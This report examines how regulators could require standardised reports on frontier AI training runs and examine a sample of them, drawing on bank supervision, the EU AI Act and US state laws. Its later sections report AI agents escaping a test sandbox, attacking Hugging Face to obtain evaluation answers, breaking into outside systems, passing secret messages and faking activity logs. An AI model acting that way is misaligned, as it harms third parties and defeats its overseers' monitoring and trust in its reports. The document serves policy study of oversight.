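# Standardised Reporting and Sampled Examination of Frontier AI Training Runs by Regulators

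## Training runs, reports and examinations

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies make them in training runs, which are planned uses of computing power to make a model learn from data. A run may create a new model or continue training an existing one. Governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Under one proposal, every frontier developer would file a standard report on each large run, and a public authority would then pick a few runs to examine in depth. No regulator yet does both for AI, though American bank regulators have worked in a similar way for decades.

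### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. During training, software feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Because of this cost, developers spend a long time planning before training begins.

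*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reconstructs the usual order of work. Three to twelve months before the main run, the developer plans its infrastructure and has a rough idea of the model's size. One to three months before, engineers design the architecture (the layout of the network) and estimate how much data they need. Two to six weeks before, they run scaling experiments, which are small trial runs that help them choose settings and predict how much computing power the full-size model will need. In the last days or weeks, the developer commits the chips and fixes the configuration. The main run, called pre-training, typically lasts two to six months. These timings are approximate because little public information was available, and the study drew partly on informal conversations with company employees.

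Post-training is any training after pre-training, the first and largest stage. One example is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. Developers used to spend little computing power on post-training, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20% of the computing budget for its R1 model on it. Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable without a new pre-training run, and a reporting rule that covered only pre-training would not cover the change. It is also getting harder to say when a run starts and ends, because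 if a company updates a model continuously, its training has no obvious first or last day.

Many developers then use the model inside the company before releasing it to the public, or without releasing it at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) singles out the uses that shape a developer's own research and infrastructure, including AI research, generating training data, and testing other models.

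Outsiders mainly see that last stage. Once a model is public, anyone with access can test it and read whatever the developer has published. Before that, outsiders may know that a company has a large cluster of chips, but not what the chips are computing. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only company with a recently released reasoning model that had shared details of its training methods. Internal use is even harder to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The paper also describes enforcement as circular, because a regulator needs facts such as a model's training compute and uses to show that a law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A reporting duty avoids this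 problem only if it is triggered by something the developer must measure and declare itself.

### Why laws count operations

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, triggers most existing and proposed rules. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. A cluster that sustained 10^18 FLOP per second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

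A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that counts as a model that may pose systemic risk, unless its provider shows otherwise.

Erben and colleagues give several reasons for basing legal thresholds on training compute. Compute is related to capability, and a developer can estimate it while still planning a model. Lawmakers could have picked a measure closer to danger, such as scores on tests of hazardous abilities, but those scores exist only once there is a model to test. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold applies to rich companies and leaves most small ones alone. Outsiders such as cloud providers could help to check the figure without seeing trade secrets.

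Training compute is only loosely related to a model's capabilities. More pre-training compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting the next piece of text, but it is less useful for predicting average performance across many tasks, and a poor predictor of performance on any single task. This matters for regulation because some concerns, such as help with biological weapons, involve one narrow family of tasks. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Meanwhile, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, a pace that produces a tenfold rise in about a year and a half. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models as training runs grow, while some capable models fall below it as methods improve.

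Supporters of thresholds mostly concede this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says thresholds are used mainly because they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance easily, though imperfectly. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its short title with the study for the Commission, describes a threshold's main function as that of an "initial filter". Such a filter is good enough to determine who has to file a report, but someone still has to work out which of the reported models deserve concern.

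### The two steps in an invented case

Suppose five developers carry out runs above the threshold and in one year file four, three, two, two and one reports, for a total of twelve. Each is a common report, meaning that the questions, definitions and due dates are the same for every developer. The regulator's staff read all twelve but have the time and money for only three examinations. An examination is an in-depth review by a public authority of a run, a model or a developer's controls, using non-public evidence.

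Staff choose two of the three runs because they look more dangerous, or more likely to be misreported, than the rest. One produced a model that scores far better on standard tests than its reported compute would suggest, so either the developer has found a much better method or the figure is wrong. The other produced a model that is already writing training code inside the company, and the section of its report on safety tests has little detail. These two runs make up a risk-focused sample. For the third examination, the regulator takes a very small random sample by drawing one run by lot from the remaining ten, so that each has a one-in-ten chance.

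Examiners spend some weeks on each run selected by lot. They compare the reported compute with the developer's own logs, talk to the engineers and repeat some of the tests. For example, they might examine an unremarkable run by the smallest developer and find that the logs show twice the reported compute. The regulator would have had no reason to examine that run from the paperwork alone.

If exactly one of the ten remaining reports is false, it has a 0.1 chance of being drawn this year. If examiners who look at it would notice the falsehood four times in five, the chance of finding it, called the detection probability for that report, is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If one of the five developers carried out a thirteenth run and never reported it, sampling from the twelve reports cannot find it. Finding an undeclared run takes other evidence, such as a tip from an employee or records from a cloud provider.

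Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because a regulator can evaluate only so many models thoroughly, and they suggested targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced. The threshold can be lower when reporting and examination are separate steps, because crossing it then only requires filing a report. The shortage of examiners limits how many of the reported runs can be examined.

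### The banking precedent

American banks have long been subject to a similar system. Every national bank, state member bank and insured nonmember bank files a "call report" on its finances as of the last day of each quarter, according to the *Central Data Repository Public Data Distribution* of the FFIEC, the council that coordinates the federal bank regulators. The name dates from a time when regulators called for some of these reports on surprise dates. The forms vary with a bank's size and whether it has foreign offices, but they are close enough for the agencies to compare each bank with its own past and with similar banks. Examiners use the figures to decide where to look. Federal and state supervisors adopted a risk-focused approach in 1997, described in *Risk-Focused, Forward-Looking Safety and Soundness Supervision* (2021) from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. Under this approach,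 they put more work into high-risk areas, do a baseline check where risk is low, and follow the call reports between visits to plan the next one. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has gone further for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. In *Examinations* (2025), it ended the examination tasks that only its own policy had required at these banks, effective January 2026, and told examiners to rely on quarterly off-site analysis to focus their visits.

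Bank supervision is an imperfect parallel, though, because bank regulators vary how deeply they look but do not skip banks. The law requires a full on-site examination of every bank every 12 to 18 months. The OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) describes how the agencies relaxed the rule in September 2026. They raised the asset limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion for well-run banks, which only lengthened the time between some examinations. A regulator that examined three of twelve AI runs would leave nine unexamined. Tax authorities are a better comparison on this point because they check only a small share of returns.

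Teams of examiners work full time at the largest and most complex banks, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018). Frontier developers are few, large and complicated, so the analogy with banking, if it holds, may support resident teams at least as much as occasional visits.

### Off-site review and on-site examination

Examiners can do some of their work from documents alone. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) lists policies, audit reports, strategic plans, board minutes and financial data as well suited to off-site review. Examiners have to find on site what the documents leave out. The FDIC requires that they have access to all of a bank's records and employees during an examination, and the OCC's handbook refers to "prompt and unrestricted access". With that access, they can test individual transactions to see whether the bank's controls work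 as its managers describe. According to the FDIC, rapid growth, a change of external auditor, high staff turnover and anonymous tips are among the off-site signs that may bring a visit forward.

In the invented case, the regulator reviews all twelve reports off-site and goes on site for three. The equivalent of transaction testing would be tracing a figure from the report back to the logs of the machines that did the training.

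Where examiners keep evidence can matter as much as where they work. In 2025 an intruder got into OCC email accounts that held sensitive information about banks. According to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*, the federal bank agencies agreed in July 2026 that examiners may inspect highly sensitive material, such as network diagrams, on site or through the bank's own systems instead of taking copies. A bank still cannot simply refuse to show it. AI developers have material at least as attractive to thieves, especially the weights of unreleased models, so a similar arrangement would probably suit them too.

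In this report, an audit is a similar review carried out by a private body. It differs from an examination in who does the work and under whose authority. In practice, the two often overlap. FDIC examiners try to test the work of a bank's auditors rather than repeat it, and they read the external auditors' working papers where they have serious concerns.

### Where the disagreement starts

All sides accept that developers know far more about their models than governments do. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, names aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as other fields where governments supervise companies that have more expertise than they do. AI is more unusual in having so few companies. A regulator can therefore get to know each developer well, but comparison with peers, which banking supervisors rely on heavily, is less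 useful. If there are five developers, for example, an odd figure from one can be compared with only four others.

People draw four different conclusions from this. Some want reports from every developer and examination of a few runs. Others want reports without routine examination. Wills argues for continuous supervision, in which public staff assigned to a company have standing rights to information and regular reports are only the first layer. A fourth camp wants private auditors to do the close inspection. The four camps disagree over what a report should contain, whether anyone can check its figures, how to choose what to examine, whether developers will change what they report to avoid scrutiny, and whether governments can find capable examiners and get them access to developers.

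## The case for reports from every developer and examination of a few runs

A government that wrote detailed safety rules for frontier AI today would probably have to rewrite them soon. A rule drafted before the growth of post-training, for example, would have covered the wrong stage of development. Supporters of standardised reports and selective examination would rather have the regulator collect information from every developer first, closely examine the few runs that worry it, and add firmer rules once it knows what they should contain.

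Reporting requirements were proposed early in the debate over frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed registration and reporting among the basic building blocks of regulation, as a way to give regulators visibility. The paper also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, which makes it hard for lawmakers to list in advance what they want to prevent.

### Information and discretion

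Much of the argument for the design comes from Wills, although he would go further and give supervisors a continuing role at each company. In his blog post, supervision means giving public servants the power to collect information and discretion over what to do with it. He takes the model from banking, where supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before they go on sale, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They can do this without suspecting a breach or opening a formal investigation. An AI regulator with the same powers would avoid the circular enforcement problem that weakens current AI laws.

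Discretion lets officials fit their response to the concern. If a report showed that a developer had started using an unreleased model to write its training code, a supervisor could ask for an explanation, suggest a safeguard informally, insist on one, or delay the model's release. With a fixed rule, lawmakers would have had to foresee the practice and choose the remedy years earlier. Wills adds that companies have a reason to be frank with supervisors, because it can earn them lighter oversight.

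His scheme would legally bar companies from training a frontier model above a compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors would ask for more about any system or practice that raised concerns, and could sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay releases, demand modifications and, in extreme cases, revoke licences. Supervisors would also learn about a company's unannounced gains in capability and how its own staff use AI.

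Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve their goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies to which supervision would apply.

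The same condition limits how much supervision he can justify. By his own standard, posting staff at every developer would be unnecessary if common reports and a few examinations a year were enough to manage the risks, and the examinations would be unnecessary if reports alone were enough. The middle design therefore depends on the claim, not yet tested on AI developers, that reports alone leave too much unchecked and that a few examinations would fix most of it.

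There are practical reasons to think it plausible. Reports are quick to read, while examinations are slow and expensive. In the invented case, the developers of the nine unexamined runs would only have to fill in the form. The reports also help the regulator decide where to send its examiners, and the examiners' findings show how far it can trust the reports nobody checked. If two of the three examinations found that developers had left post-training out of their compute figures, the regulator would suspect the other nine reports and could reword the question for next year. A developer that cannot tell whether examiners will come also has a reason to get its figures right, though how strong a reason depends on the odds of examination and the penalty.

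### Risks that build up across companies

Common reports can also reveal a weakness that several developers share, which examiners would miss if they looked at one model at a time. Suppose five developers each rely on a monitoring program to catch misbehaviour by their AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves. Each program has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all five fail in the same year is about one in 3.2 million (0.05^5) if the programs are unrelated, but close to 5% if every developer has installed the same program with the same flaw. An examiner who visited one company would find a 5% risk either way. Someone could notice the shared program by reading all five reports together, provided the companies had all answered the same question.

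*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares current AI governance with bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators then focused on whether each bank was sound on its own. Many banks had built up similar exposures to the housing market, so they suffered losses at the same time when house prices fell. Later reforms added "macro-prudential" rules, which deal with risks to the whole financial system. The paper proposes an equivalent for the models that AI developers use internally.

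The proposal has two layers. In the first, an early-warning layer, developers would send structured reports to a government clearinghouse. The reports would cover security breaches, signs that models can act autonomously, and dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The clearinghouse would pass each report to specialists who could prepare defences in their fields. The second layer would use a formula to adjust a developer's safeguards based on the effective compute at risk, the cumulative hours of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and a score for how robustly the model is aligned. If capabilities grew faster, the required safeguards would tighten automatically, much as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital under the international Basel III rules.

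American banks had filed call reports for many decades before the 2008 crisis, but the reports did not prevent it. Regulators can miss a pattern in the data or fail to act on one they see. The automatic safeguards are meant to address the failure to act, but they depend on good measures, and the ones proposed are untried. For example, a developer could raise its total of red-teaming hours by testing for longer without testing any better.

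A regulator with comparable reports from every developer could notice a weakness that several of them share, which a regulator reviewing models one at a time would probably miss. This is a reason to collect reports from every developer even if examiners will never visit most of the runs. A sample of examinations cannot replace the reports, because three examinations, for example, would not show what five developers have in common.

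### The drawbacks on Wills's list

Wills describes several ways supervision can go wrong. Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially where companies can pay far more than the government does. He calls this a weak form of regulatory capture. Officials with wide discretion may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may find it hard to know how to comply. Overzealous supervisors may hold back useful inventions, and their remit may expand until they give less attention to the most serious risks. The information they hold also makes them a target for hackers.

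Standard reports and examination of only a few runs would ease some of these problems. Visiting examiners have less time to grow close to a company than staff who deal with it all year, though they may still hope to work there. With a form of fixed questions, every developer knows what it has to report. If the regulator draws some runs by lot, officials don't choose those runs, and a company would struggle to argue that it had been singled out. Officials would still have full discretion over which runs to pick for risk, and over what to do about anything they found.

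Standardised reports might make the security problem worse, because they would put details of every developer's unreleased models in one place. The regulator could reduce the danger by keeping weights and source code out of the reports and having examiners inspect them on site, as American bank examiners are now allowed to do with banks' most sensitive material.

### How the EU AI Act works, step by step

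The closest regime in force is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The duties on providers, the companies that put these models on the European market, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed duties for a separate category of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

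Suppose the smallest developer in the invented case, whose logs showed twice the compute it had reported, has a new model that will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets before the main run, so the company should often be able to notify the Commission while training is still under way. It may argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission has providers send these documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform. If the company does not notify the Commission, but the Commission learns of the model some other way, it can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

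The company must also write technical documentation, including details of the development process, and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers give this documentation to the AI Office on request, whereas American banks file their call reports without being asked. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

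A standard report also exists, but under a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories send the AI Office a "Model Report" on each such model. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. X had accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. A company outside the code must show in some other way that it complies, so the AI Office cannot count on the same document from every developer.

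Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and any further information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

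The AI Office can next evaluate the model under Article 92 if the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 also requires the Commission to set procedural rules for evaluations in a separate legal act, including how it will choose those experts. If an evaluation finds problems, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risks. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

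Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to Mondaq, a provider can incur these fines for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation.

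These powers are less certain to expose the developer's false compute figure. The AI Office could ask for the figure under Article 91, and the company could repeat the wrong number. Testing the model's behaviour would not show how many operations went into training it, so an examiner would need to read the logs and interview the engineers. Mondaq lists powers to inspect premises and interview people for certain AI systems, such as those a provider builds on its own model, but not for the models themselves. The AI Office could demand the logs as documents. It could presumably also visit a company whose chatbot runs on the company's own model, although the visit would formally concern the chatbot. Bank examiners have much wider access and do not face this restriction.

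### The first requests for information

The Commission began using its powers within a month, almost certainly on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents model providers and has dealt with the AI Office on their behalf, gives that date for the first requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week. Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, and Mondaq's date probably comes from her post.

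The requests followed two incidents. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had first reviewed documents the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient.

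One set of requests dealt with safety, covering model security, independent external evaluation, and how companies monitor their models on the market. Virkkunen said in October that this set had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the firms questioned.

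The other set concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq puts their number at more than 30, but Virkkunen spoke of about 20. Her figure fits better with the Commission's statement on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies in all.

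Mätzler notes that the letters were headed "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers wrongly, but a provider of general-purpose models can be fined under Article 101 for ignoring a request.

The AI Office seems to have chosen the recipients in two ways. It sent safety questions to all or most of the companies at the frontier, including ones with no known incident, so the questions worked rather like a common report that the regulator requests when it sees the need. For copyright, it chose companies with a visible gap in their disclosures. This second method takes little effort, but it will not catch a company that publishes a complete and false summary.

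The Commission then sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models. In September it was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cited the technology site Heise. A Commission spokesman said in October that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but would not say what. As of early December, there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92, or of a formal proceeding or fine arising from the requests.

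The Commission has tested at least one frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos. American export control orders delayed the test by months, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. It is unclear whether the test relied on the Commission's legal powers or Anthropic's agreement.

### Whether the Act covers training, and how the AI Office chooses

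The summer's incidents happened during testing, which led to a dispute over whether the Act applies at that stage. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, said the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

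Even on the Commission's reading, the Act applies to a model in testing only after something goes wrong. A developer that trained a model and used it only inside the company, without incident, might be outside the Commission's authority. The proposal for common reports is broader because the training run triggers the duty to report, whether or not the model reaches the market.

The Act also lets the Commission choose which models to evaluate. Articles 91 and 92 do not set a number of evaluations, an interval between them or a method of selection, and the EU has not adopted a sampling plan. In July Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, urged the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models because it had few enforcement staff. She also warned it not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because no incident had yet drawn attention to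 them.

The AI Office has several ways to find suspicious cases. Mätzler reports that it has launched a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint from one of these businesses could be grounds for opening an inquiry. Such tips may also be the AI Office's best chance of learning about an undeclared run.

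Random selection would be harder to fit into the law. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. That wording does not rule out evaluations without an alert, so the Commission might lawfully choose a systemic-risk model at random. But a company could object that random selection does not investigate any risk, and the Commission would have to persuade a court that checking unremarkable models is part of finding the dangerous ones. Its legal position would be stronger if the procedural rules described such checks in advance.

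### Britain's missing powers

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' agreement. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that relying on agreement was not enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

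Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence also showed that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. This supports common reports as much as access, since a regulator can hardly compare two companies' assurances when each defines "safe" differently.

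The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. AISI would continue to provide technical evidence. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or forbid a model's deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and undergo a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Unlike the disputed European rules, these safeguards would clearly apply during a model's development.

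The British proposal seems to involve checking every designated system rather than a sample. That would be manageable if ministers designated only a few, but developers now update their models often, and each material change would start another assessment. Standardised reports could help the regulator decide which changes were large enough to need a new assessment.

A statute would not settle everything, because most of the leading developers, as the committee acknowledges, have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The EU's long wait for Mythos also shows that American export controls can delay even a regulator with legal powers and a much larger market. At the end of November, in the Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could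 check how developers manage their risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to decline.

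## The case for reports without routine examination

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, tell the state about serious accidents and protect staff who raise concerns. The state can sue companies that don't comply, but the law does not provide for examinations. Supporters of this approach think it brings most of the benefit of closer oversight at low cost. Some opponents of examination don't want a specialist AI regulator at all, because they expect the biggest companies to shape its rules. They would rather rely on lawsuits, competition and the laws that already apply to every business.

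### Why California started with disclosure

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of leading developers' safety practices and a kill switch for their models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom then asked three experts for advice, and they led the work on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

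Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI companies had no settled norms for transparency and disclosed too little about where they got their data, how they secured and tested their models, and what happened after release. Lawmakers with so little information could easily choose the wrong rules, and early choices are hard to undo. The report therefore recommended that companies publish information to standards set by policymakers. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and creating a system for reporting harmful incidents. Existing agencies might be able to deal with some of the problems that incident reports uncovered, perhaps without new powers specific to AI.

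That last point helps the case against a new body of examiners, but the report did not endorse any bill, and it called its approach "trust but verify". It drew on consumer products and the energy industry to argue that governments should use companies' expertise and also have their safety claims checked independently. The report therefore only partly supports requiring reports without checking them.

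Disclosure also has a political advantage, because people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what a safe developer would do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* included contributors who had "disagreed bitterly" about SB 1047. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

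### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing model. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

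A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law lists ten topics the framework must address, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and what it does about models that get around oversight during internal use, but it leaves the answers to the company.

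| What the developer provides | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
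| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

Every frontier developer's transparency report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the documents they already publish with a new model, which keeps the cost down, and they can redact trade secrets and security details.

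The transparency report does not have to state the model's training compute, so in the invented case nobody would have asked the smallest developer for the figure that it reported falsely. A developer needs no transparency report for a model it keeps for internal use. The state learns of such a model, if at all, from the confidential summaries, and these will contain little if the company assesses the risks of internal use only lightly.

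A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- tampering with a model's weights, gaining unauthorised access to them or stealing them, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

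The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also produce an anonymised summary every year. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The Act gives the office no power to inspect a developer, demand the evidence behind a report or order a change.

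The attorney general enforces the Act and can sue a large developer for a missing document, an unreported incident, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of its own framework. A company has a defence for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company liable to pay it. Frontier developers with lower revenue have some of the same duties but face no civil penalty under the Act for ignoring its reporting rules.

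With no examiners, the state relies heavily on insiders to expose a false report. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer outside that group who noticed a false statement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

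### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that both use California's threshold of 10^26 operations and require frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Each law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based, which in practice includes every major frontier developer.

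The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which New York adds an oversight office. An office with its own specialist staff could compare one developer's filings with another's, and California's emergency planners are an odd choice for that job. How far New York moves away from California's model will depend on whether the office can question what developers send it. The act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no practice to judge yet. In support of the act before the governor signed it, Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* pointed out that Wall Street stayed after New York began requiring financial institutions, in 2017, to run cybersecurity programmes, document them and report breaches.

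Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. These audits start in 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of the new American rules. Illinois will therefore not rely on reports alone, although private bodies will carry out the audits.

Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth favours reports over examinations, because examinations take far more staff time, but it also makes it more likely that nobody will read the reports carefully.

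### SB 53's first year

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of the law. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to outside software libraries. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the hacking evaluation.

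None of this triggered SB 53's reporting requirement. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had reported injuries or damage on the scale the law defines as catastrophic, so the attack could only have qualified under the law's category for deception.

That category is less clear. KQED read the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even so,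 the argument for a mandatory report looked stronger after the investigation than it had at the hearing.

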